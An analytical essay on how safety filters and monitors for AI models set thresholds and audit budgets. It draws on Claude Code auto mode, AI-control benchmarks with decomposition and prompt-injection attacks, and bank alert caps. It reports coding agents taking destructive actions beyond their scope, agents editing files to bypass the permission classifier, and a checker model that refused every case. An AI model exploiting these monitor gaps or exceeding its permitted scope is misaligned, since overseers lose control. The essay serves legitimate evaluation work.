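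Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system, but the two figures are hard to compare. The 0.38% is an increase over the unguarded model's refusals, about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and it comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. With a different set of rules, written for the wider range of weapons in the red-teaming, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, which received most of the 2025 red-teamers' effort, refused about 44%. The previous-generation system that the team rebuilt for the 2026 comparison refused only 0.073%. That rebuilt system had no exchange classifiers, cascades or probes, so they can't account for most of the fall from 0.38%.

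The original system's thresholds also had to meet limits on false alarms rather than a quota. Besides the 0.5% limit on multi-turn conversations, *Constitutional Classifiers* lists limits of 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts and 5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that filters tend to refuse. The resulting system blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts that its developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the unfiltered model.

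### Two rules in one cascade

Anthropic used a different rule to set the threshold for each stage of the two-stage cascade. It limited the small classifier's miss rate by setting the threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and it set the larger classifier's threshold by quota. This makes sense because a harmful exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second, while a benign exchange that the first stage flags only requires some extra computing.

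The amount of computing the filters need depends on the escalation rate, which is the share of exchanges passed to a larger classifier. Suppose running the small classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of computing. The larger classifier takes about three times as much per exchange but handles only about 10% of them, which adds 0.3 units. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the total, as the paper reports. In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier and takes almost no computing, because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. About 5.5% of exchanges go on to the larger classifier, so the total is about 0.165 units, or one-eighth of the earlier total. The computing needed is then almost exactly proportional to the escalation rate. If a surge of unusual but harmless requests doubled that rate, it would double the computing without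 necessarily changing the refusal rate.

For an escalated exchange, the final system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the larger classifier's score and compares the sum with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the larger classifier are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so one can often correct the other.

OpenAI built its first stage differently, according to its paper. A fast classifier checks only the topic, for instance whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then looks for harm. The escalation rate therefore depends on how many people ask about biology, so a new course or a disease outbreak could raise it a great deal with no change in misuse.

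### Google's weighted errors

Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold τ that minimised

loss(τ) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false alarms on benign security questions have a weight of 2. The team wanted the probes almost never to flag ordinary users, but thought it acceptable to flag a security question now and then.

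They chose the thresholds using only two of their datasets, one of short ordinary prompts and one of short attacks. The rule amounts to minimising 50f + 5m, where f is the false-alarm rate on the ordinary prompts and m is the miss rate on the attacks. The weight of 2 affected only the score they later used to compare filters. In the running example, this rule would put the threshold at about 2.27, where the filter flags 1.2% of benign exchanges and misses 23% of harmful ones.

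The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of people, so they favor benign users over safety less than they seem to. When one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the rule in effect treats one miss as about as bad as 100 false alarms. If harm became ten times rarer, the threshold would stay the same, and the same weights would equate one miss with 1,000 false alarms. The rule is therefore a third way to arrive at a fixed threshold, and it responds to a surge just as an error-rate target does.

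The team first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The table shows the error rates under both weights for the design they selected. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted loss, so the two columns may differ in the trained probe as well as the threshold.

| Test set | Kind of error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
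|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Benign security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Benign security conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attack prompts | Misses | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 39.4% |
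| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | Misses | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The weighted score for the probe in the first column is 2.64%, but the rates behind it range from 0.7% to 42.5%. The team made the test sets differ from the data used to choose the threshold. For instance, none of the ordinary prompts used to choose it involved coding, while all those in the short-prompt test did. Some test sets were also small. The rates for benign security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the 11.5% is probably seven false alarms in 61 conversations.

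Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false-alarm rate, which would have been an error-rate target, but found the results too confusing. With a hard limit, a probe just over the limit fails while an almost identical one just under it passes. A weighted sum changes smoothly, so researchers have good reason to prefer it when ranking dozens of designs, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how often the filter will wrongly flag them.

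The best results came from combining the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the roughly 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain. Past some point, sending more prompts to the language model made the combined system worse. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini, but the published error rates describe the research tests.

### Instructions that act as a threshold

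A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives no score to compare with a threshold, but its developers can still make it stricter or more lenient by rewording its instructions. Kramár and colleagues tested nine versions of the instructions for a language model that looks for cyberattacks: the original, supplied by other colleagues, and eight they wrote themselves. For each model they tried, rewording the instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold, since the nine versions traced out a curve along which misses fell as false alarms rose. None of the new versions had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original.

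Anthropic's filter for Claude Code's auto mode has two stages, which receive the same text except for the last instruction. In the first stage, Anthropic instructs the model to "err on the side of blocking" and answer at once. In the second, it instructs the model to reason carefully. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

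When the filter launched in March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had been overeager, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% by clearing about 95% of the benign actions that the first stage had flagged. It also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the attempted leaks.

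The 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52, and with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p̂ from n cases, in the version due to Wilson, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For p̂ = 9/52 this gives 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is harder to interpret, because no whole number of misses out of 52 produces it. Three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.

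The interval accounts only for chance, and the 52 cases were not a random sample. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which tends to make a filter perform better on them than on new ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

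Claude Code's auto mode has a separate limit on blocks, three in a row or twenty in a session, which works almost in the opposite way to a quota. When flags surge, an operator with a quota raises the threshold and lets more through. Under auto mode's limit, the classifier stays as strict as before, but the agent can no longer continue freely, and the session ends if it is running unattended.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger the limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take an average of 5,000 checked actions if errors were independent. They often aren't, because an agent may retry the same harmless command and be blocked again for the same reason. The limit also offers only partial protection against an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions. At a miss rate of 17%, again with independent errors, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the first three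 attempts gets through. Dangerous actions that the classifier approves don't count towards the limit.

### From 17% misses to 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. They used AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and delete old files or branches of code. Each request makes the user's aim clear, but often leaves its exact scope unclear. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" when some of the jobs belong to a colleague. An answer key lists what the agent may change for each request. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond the key, and auto mode allowed 115 of those.

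The gap from 17% is partly because many of the actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check read-only actions or edits to files inside the project, on the reasoning that users can review and undo the edits with version control. In the benchmark, the files that recorded jobs and stored objects were inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it often edited the record directly. In this way 51 of the 142 unsafe actions bypassed the classifier. It checked the other 91 and missed 64 of them, or 70%.

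The overall miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that bypass the classifier, plus the share that reach it times its own miss rate:

0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.81.

If the classifier's miss rate were 17% instead of 70%, the total miss rate would still be 47%. If nothing had bypassed the classifier, the total would be 70%. Either the bypass or the harder cases alone would therefore make the original 17% a poor guide. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they built their test to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test environment probably exaggerates the bypass too, since it withheld some of the usual commands and kept records in files that many real projects wouldn't contain.

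The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones. This puts it almost exactly on the diagonal of the ROC plot, where a filter does no better than guessing. Moving such a filter along the diagonal to meet a quota or an error-rate target would only change how many actions it blocks, safe and unsafe alike.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The checkers missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. These rates cover only actions that a checker reviewed, so the 54% should be compared with the earlier 70%, not the 81%. The 54% comes from 13 misses in 24 actions. When the team resubmitted the same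 24 actions in two later experiments, the checker missed 10 and 16 of them.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, even though the request never mentioned ownership. The team then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False alarms also fell, to 2% or 3%, whereas changing the threshold could not have reduced both.

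| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overeager actions and ordinary tool calls, March 2026 | 17% | 0.4% |
| AmPermBench, all actions, April 2026 | 81% | 20% |
| AmPermBench, checked actions only, April 2026 | 70% | 32% |
| AmPermBench, checked actions only, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |
| The November actions with the rules stated | 8% | 2% |

The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than anything a real user is likely to write. Still, the experiment shows that much of the 81% measures how often the checker failed to guess an unwritten rule. Whether to count that as the filter's failure depends on what one expects of the filter. An operator might reasonably want it to block a deletion whenever ownership is unclear, but would then have to accept more interruptions.

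More capable checkers did not solve the problem. In Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same company missed slightly more actions than the default. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, because the model refused to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In a separate test of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

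Showing the checker the output of earlier commands reduced misses only when the rules were stated. In a common procedure that the team ran with several models, misses fell from 9% to 2% with the rules stated, but stayed at around 60% with the original requests. A command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show whose job it is, so a checker may need the earlier output to apply a rule about ownership. Anthropic withholds such output from its classifier because it might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

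Sometimes the full command and the user's wishes are not enough to tell whether an action is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had asked for it, and the tool overwrote the project's source code. An alternative system first ran the command in an isolated copy and reported its effects to the model that decides whether to approve commands. That model blocked the command, and the agent found a safe way to finish the job.

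In an August 2026 update, Anthropic reported how its classifier performed on attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had inserted into records of coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about each project, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic did not give a false-alarm rate for the new version in the update, so some of the gain could come from greater strictness. Anthropic also reported that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted to test human reviewers.

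### When only the trigger rate is public

Developers often publish how frequently a filter triggers without saying how often it is right. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic expected that model's safety classifiers to trigger 85% less often than before. On the FrontierBench benchmark, they triggered in 5% of cases, down from 42%. These classifiers block some requests with legitimate uses, such as searching compiled software for vulnerabilities, so a drop this large probably spares many users needless refusals.

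But the trigger rate can fall because the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because Anthropic has raised a threshold, or because it has decided to allow requests that it used to forbid. If every FrontierBench task is legitimate, a lower trigger rate there means fewer false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifiers miss.

Anthropic's August announcement reports that about 10% of auto-mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the filter is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous. Someone would have to read a sample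 of the blocked actions to find out which explanation is right.

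## What is missed when review capacity sets the limit?

When a filter refers exchanges to human reviewers, the number of reviewers sets the quota. If each case takes ten minutes and a reviewer can read for six hours a day, 28 reviewers can handle about 1,000 cases a day. They sort the day's exchanges by score and read only the top 1,000. In the running example, where 1,000 of the 1,000,000 daily exchanges are harmful, this puts the threshold at 3.24, and the reviewers find 405 of the harmful ones. They miss the other 595 because of how many people the company hired, and nobody has to decide that missing them is acceptable.

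*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) recommends this kind of procedure to security analysts. They work down the list from the highest score until their time runs out, whereas thresholds set by hand usually produce too many alerts or too few. Each additional review finds less than the one before:

| Reviews a day | Harmful exchanges found | Harmful share of the additional reviews |
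|---|---|---|
| 500 | 296 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 405 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 512 | 11% |
| 4,000 | 615 | 5% |

The last column matters for hiring. A company that reviews 1,000 flags a day has an overall precision of 40%, but only 11% of the next 1,000 flags would be correct. Whether that justifies another 28 salaries depends on how bad the harm is.

As in the earlier surge, better ranking can't help much once harmful items far outnumber the reviews. In *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), reviewers could check 144 of 720 answers, of which 360 were wrong. Even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unread, and ranking by risk left 60.5%. More worryingly, a ranked queue can look productive while an entire kind of error goes unreviewed. One ranking put all but 6.7% of the answers with altered numbers in front of the reviewers, but none of the answers that distorted the scope of a claim.

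The order of arrival matters too, because live reviewers can't wait for the day's full list. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed alerts from a system that detects network intrusions, with a rolling cap of ten alerts. In one dataset, earlier alerts had filled the queue, so the cap discarded both alerts from a real attack, even though four of the system's five detectors agreed on them. Raising the cap recovered them. The paper presents this as a counterexample, not a failure rate. In another test, the ten-alert cap kept both attacks, while a five-alert cap lost both.

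*PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments and compares two policies for allocating analysts' time. One flags a set share of payments based on recent scores, and the other flags payments above a set probability of fraud. Both respond to the length of the queue. With a good scoring model, the share-based policy did worse on average in every scenario. The difference was small at normal staffing, but with half the analysts, the share-based policy had a loss share of 0.399, compared with 0.314 for the probability-based policy. The share-based policy flagged the same share each hour however suspicious the payments were, and more of its alerts expired before anyone read them.

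Reviewers can also respond to overload by reading faster. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines a coverage ratio, C/(VL), where C is the reviewer time available, V is the number of outputs that need review, and L is the time one proper review takes. When the ratio falls below one, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less carefully, and the stated quota doesn't show which they did.

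### Two kinds of audit budget

Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, usually judge a monitor by what it catches within a fixed audit budget. The budget can be a quota, set as a share of all output, or a cap on the false-alarm rate, set as a share of benign output. The table shows the running example under a 2% budget of each kind, at three levels of harm.

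| Harmful share of traffic | Catch rate, budget of 2% of all output | Catch rate, budget of 2% of benign output | Share of all output flagged under the benign budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 77.5% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 82.8% | 10.1% |

In the first row, it makes almost no difference which budget a researcher means. In the last row, the benign budget allows a catch rate four times as high, but only because it permits five times as many reviews. The two meanings give similar results when harm is rare compared with the budget, so with a budget of only 0.1%, the results would differ even in the first row.

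### When no threshold fits the budget

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses the benign version. The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work, with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. The other kind is prompt injection, which in this benchmark arrives in a tool's output, such as an email. A monitor reads the transcript as it grows and gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10. A single score at or above the threshold flags the whole transcript, so the false-alarm rate here is the share of benign transcripts flagged.

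The team reports recall, the share of attacks caught, at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They reject the F1 score because it depends on prevalence, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use. For example, one of their monitors reads the whole conversation but rates only the agent's latest action. Running on Google's Gemma 4 model, it caught 94% of decomposition attacks. If its false-alarm rate were the full 10%, its F1 would be about 0.95 on the benchmark but about 0.02 where one transcript in a thousand is harmful.

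Pramod and colleagues note that the two meanings of an audit budget coincide in deployment, where misuse is rare. They differ widely in the benchmark, because the decomposition test has 1,059 harmful transcripts and only 525 benign ones. A budget of 10% of all transcripts would allow 158 reviews, which could catch at most 15% of the attacks.

Some monitors could not meet the 10% budget at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest score to 63% of benign transcripts, a threshold at that score flags all of that 63%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The table shows the lowest false-alarm rates that such monitors could reach on Gemma 4 and on Alibaba's Qwen3.6. A dash means the monitor could meet the budget.

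| What the monitor does | Gemma 4, decomposition | Gemma 4, injection | Qwen3.6, decomposition | Qwen3.6, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the intent of the whole conversation | – | 63% | – | 13% |
| Estimates the probability of harm | – | 86% | – | – |
| The same, reasoning first | – | – | – | 30% |
| Estimates it with a list of harms | – | 92% | – | – |
| The same, reasoning first | – | 22% | – | 72% |
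| Estimates it with example questions | 31% | 100% | 13% | 91% |
| The same, reasoning first | 23% | 98% | 18% | 99% |
| Estimates it with example agent tasks | 15% | 98% | – | 79% |
| The same, reasoning first | just over 10% | 91% | – | 90% |
| Lists hypotheses about the user's goal | – | 11% | – | – |

The results in the injection columns are so bad because every transcript in that test contains a malicious instruction, including the benign ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the conversation's content reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it. The four monitors that judged the agent's actions met the budget on both models and both attacks.

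A 10% false-alarm rate is already a generous limit. In the running example, it would produce about 99,900 false alarms a day, enough work for nearly 2,800 reviewers. At 2%, five of the six combinations of Gemma's three main monitors and the two attacks have no usable threshold.

Tied scores don't stop a quota from being filled, since reviewers can always take 1,000 of the tied cases, but chance or the order of arrival then decides which ones get reviewed. Coarse scores cause a milder version of the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores, and with a threshold of 9 it flagged about 14% of benign decomposition transcripts, which was over the budget. With a threshold of 10 it flagged no benign transcripts and caught 55% of the attacks. Flagging a random subset of the transcripts that scored 9 would use up the budget.

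For its main results, the team chose each threshold on the same benign transcripts it used to measure false alarms. To see how much this inflated the monitors' performance, it also set thresholds on a random tenth of the benign transcripts, measured the results on the rest, and repeated this 500 times. For decomposition attacks, the average catch rate barely changed, and the false-alarm rate averaged about 10.8%, slightly over the limit, because the thresholds fell on tied scores.

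The loss was in timing. The team credits a monitor only if its first flag comes between when the agent first commits to something harmful and the step that completes the goal. With held-out thresholds, the share of decomposition attacks for which monitors earned this credit fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The main results had used whichever permitted threshold gave the best timing, and a stricter threshold can improve timing by suppressing premature flags.

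An operator calibrates once rather than 500 times, and a single calibration can be much further off. In the split that the team reports in detail, it placed the threshold near the sixth-highest score among the 58 benign transcripts it had set aside. The Gemma monitor that judges actions then flagged too many of the remaining benign transcripts (13%), and its timing credit fell from 43% to 21%. One of the Qwen monitors flagged too few (1.3%), and its catch rate fell from 86% to 54%.

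The 10% also applies only to ordinary benign work. When the agent refused a harmful plan at the first step that would have done damage, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models. Reviewers who had planned for 10% would be overwhelmed if many users tried something harmful and the agent kept refusing.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

Banks in the United States must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced from at least 2009 until 2014, to limit the work to what its staff could handle. The bank had about 30 investigators for much of that time and more than $340 billion in assets in 2012.

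The software had two parts. One scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer and raised a fixed number of alerts a month from the top of the ranking. This was top-k review, which the software's vendor had recommended. The bank cut the number of alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew, according to a *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that the bank's parent company accepted as accurate. The other part ran 22 rules, and the bank capped alerts from the six rules that raised the most.

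The bank knew what it was missing, because from 2007 its investigators also read samples of cases just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that over the previous year an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious-activity report, with a range of 30% to 80% for individual rules. Employees wanted to lower the thresholds but didn't have enough people to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of these customers would cross the threshold later anyway, but the analysis behind that claim used a small sample and found that fewer than half did.

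A new compliance officer then ordered an end to the monthly limit on scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total afterwards ranged from 380 to 610. The thresholds no longer changed from month to month, but the bank was still leaving roughly the same cases unread. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

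Regulators later made the bank re-examine parts of the period, mostly in six-month stretches. The re-examination produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports.

| What the bank re-examined | Late reports | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps, within July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | over $220 million |
| Rule-based alerts, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | over $90 million |
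| Transfers through a money transmitter, January to June 2014 | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash-vault services, within May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the first two rows, 1,528 reports in all, to suppressed alerts. It fined the bank $185 million. The bank paid $70 million of that to the Treasury, and its payments under a settlement with prosecutors covered the rest. The parent company forfeited $528 million under the same settlement. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. It had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staffing reckless.

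The 50% doesn't show what share of the unread cases involved crime. A bank must file a report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" wrongdoing, so a report doesn't prove that any occurred. The sampled cases also came from just below the limits, where the share leading to reports should be highest. About 9% of the look-back alerts led to reports, though those alerts came from a different mix of checks.

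The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018) summarises a consultant's findings, which suggest how the yield falls as alerts rank further below the limit. Among accounts below the limits, the consultant found unexplained activity in 26 of 68 flagged by the rules and 21 of 97 flagged by the scores. The consultant also estimated that keeping the monthly limit on scored alerts at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of cutting it to 500, would have led to 561 more reports. If the limit would otherwise have been 500 throughout, that is one report for every 29 additional alerts.

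The case is weaker evidence against quotas in general, because U.S. Bank had other failings. It raised no new rule-based alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, and it failed to monitor some transfers at all. Above all, it measured its misses, found them high, and stopped measuring. A bank that kept sampling and hired more investigators when the results were bad could have used the same software with far less damage. By February 2018, when it settled, U.S. Bank itself had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

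### Sampling what the filter passed

To estimate misses, reviewers have to read some exchanges that the filter did not flag. At a threshold of 3.09, the filter in the running example flags 1,463 exchanges a day and misses 536 harmful ones among the 998,537 it passes. That is about one in 1,860, so reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges would find about five harmful ones.

This takes nearly seven times as many reviews as the flagged exchanges do, and the answer is still rough. If reviewers find exactly five misses, the 95% confidence interval for the daily number of misses runs from about 160 to 1,170, so the catch rate could be anything from 28% to 74%. Estimating the number of misses to within about 20% would take roughly 180,000 reviews. An operator can spread these over several months, but must then assume that the miss rate stays constant over that period.

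Reviewing exchanges just below the threshold finds far more misses than reviewing unflagged exchanges at random. The 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges each day include about 79 harmful ones, while 1,000 random reviews a day would find about one every two days. Near-threshold sampling is therefore a good way to judge whether a few more reviews would be worthwhile, which is what U.S. Bank's staff used it for, but a poor way to estimate the total number of misses. Those 79 are only 15% of the misses, and applying their 8% rate to all unflagged traffic would give an estimate of about 80,000 misses a day instead of 536. Reviewers also won't find a new jailbreak this way if the filter gives it a very low score.

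Reviewers can combine the two methods by sampling high scores more heavily, then giving each miss they find more weight the less likely it was to be sampled. About 22,100 unflagged exchanges a day score above 2. Using 1,900 of the 10,000 reviews on these and the other 8,100 on lower-scoring exchanges would cut the standard error of the estimate from about 230 misses to about 150. The gain is modest because 159 of the misses are among the 976,000 exchanges that score below 2, and the 8,100 reviews would find only one or two of them.

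Language models can read the sample more cheaply than people can, but their false alarms become the main problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, for rare violations, the relative error grows with the labelling model's false-alarm rate divided by the prevalence. If a model wrongly labels one benign exchange in a thousand as harmful, it adds ten false positives to the five truly harmful exchanges in the sample of 10,000. A person can check those 15 in an afternoon, but won't find any harmful exchanges the model missed.

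Some operators also check the filter against reports from other sources. OpenAI says its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief Australia. This suggests the monitor catches the problems people notice, but those are probably easier to detect than problems that go unnoticed.

### Estimating how common harm is

An operator can also try to estimate the amount of harm from the intervention rate alone. The identity r − f = π(1 − m − f) rearranges to

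π = (r − f)/(1 − m − f).

Medical researchers know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the running example, with r at 0.146%, f at 0.1% and a catch rate of 46.4%, the estimator correctly gives a prevalence of 0.1%. Multiplying this prevalence by the miss rate gives the number of misses, without anyone having to read unflagged traffic.

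Most of r consists of false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate f has a large effect on the estimate. The estimate drops to about 0.06% if the operator believes f is 0.12%, and rises to about 0.14% if the operator believes f is 0.08%. A one-fifth error in f can therefore put the estimate anywhere from about 570 to about 1,430 harmful exchanges a day. An operator needs about 96,000 exchanges known to be benign just to measure f to within one-fifth.

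The formula can easily give impossible estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points. The classifier had made 3 false alarms on 94 known negatives, a rate of 3.2%. Whenever it flagged a smaller share than that, the formula gave a negative prevalence, which the researchers set to zero. With only 94 negatives, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

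*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, 1 − m − f, is small, as it is when the filter is weak. The permission checker in Claude Code blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones, so the denominator is about −0.02 and the block rate is almost useless for estimating how many actions were unsafe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of customer-facing agents, caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect, and flagged nothing in one batch. The formula could not correct that zero, and a check this weak could easily have reported no defects in a batch that had many.

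The formula also requires that the miss rate measured on known attacks still apply to current ones. In the earlier surge, 9,000 new harmful exchanges scored lower than the old ones, and the frozen threshold flagged 0.269% of traffic. An operator who still assumed a 46% catch rate would estimate about 3,700 harmful exchanges a day, when there were 10,000.

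## Do people respond worse when alarms are many or mostly false?

The counts of harmful exchanges found by reviewers have so far assumed that a reviewer who opens a harmful exchange recognises it. People often don't. If a filter flags a share 1 − m of the harmful items, and reviewers act on a share a of those, then

combined catch rate = (1 − m) × a.

With 1,000 reviews a day, the filter in the running example sends reviewers 405 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. If they act on 60% of those, they stop 243. Lowering the threshold raises the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags (1 − m), but it also gives reviewers more to read and a larger share of false alarms, so the share of flagged harmful exchanges they act on (a) may fall.

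Hospital researchers call this alarm fatigue, a term that covers at least three effects. When there are too many flags, reviewers can't examine them all properly. When precision is low, reviewers learn that most flags are false and stop taking them seriously, even if they have plenty of time. When true cases are rare, reviewers stop expecting them and want more evidence before accepting that one is real. All three usually get worse together, because a looser filter adds mostly false flags. Few studies separate them, though each has a different remedy.

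### Approving commands in Claude Code

A coding agent that asks permission before running a command relies on a very loose filter. Every dangerous command triggers a prompt, so the filter catches 100% of them, and the combined catch rate equals the user's response rate. Anthropic measured this response rate in a study published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

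The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

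The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. The drop could come from any of the three effects, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless prompts has done more work, has seen no true alarm, and has little reason to expect one. It may also partly reflect differences between testers, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If the vendor inserted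 it after a set time, for instance, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take extra care. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The most serious gap is that Anthropic does not report the classifier's false-alarm rate on the same prompts. A classifier that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or not, would have got the same score. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier launch tests makes that very unlikely here, but those tests used other commands. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

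In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands were bad. Anthropic's comparison with plans is stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly read some of what it shows them. However, people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach.

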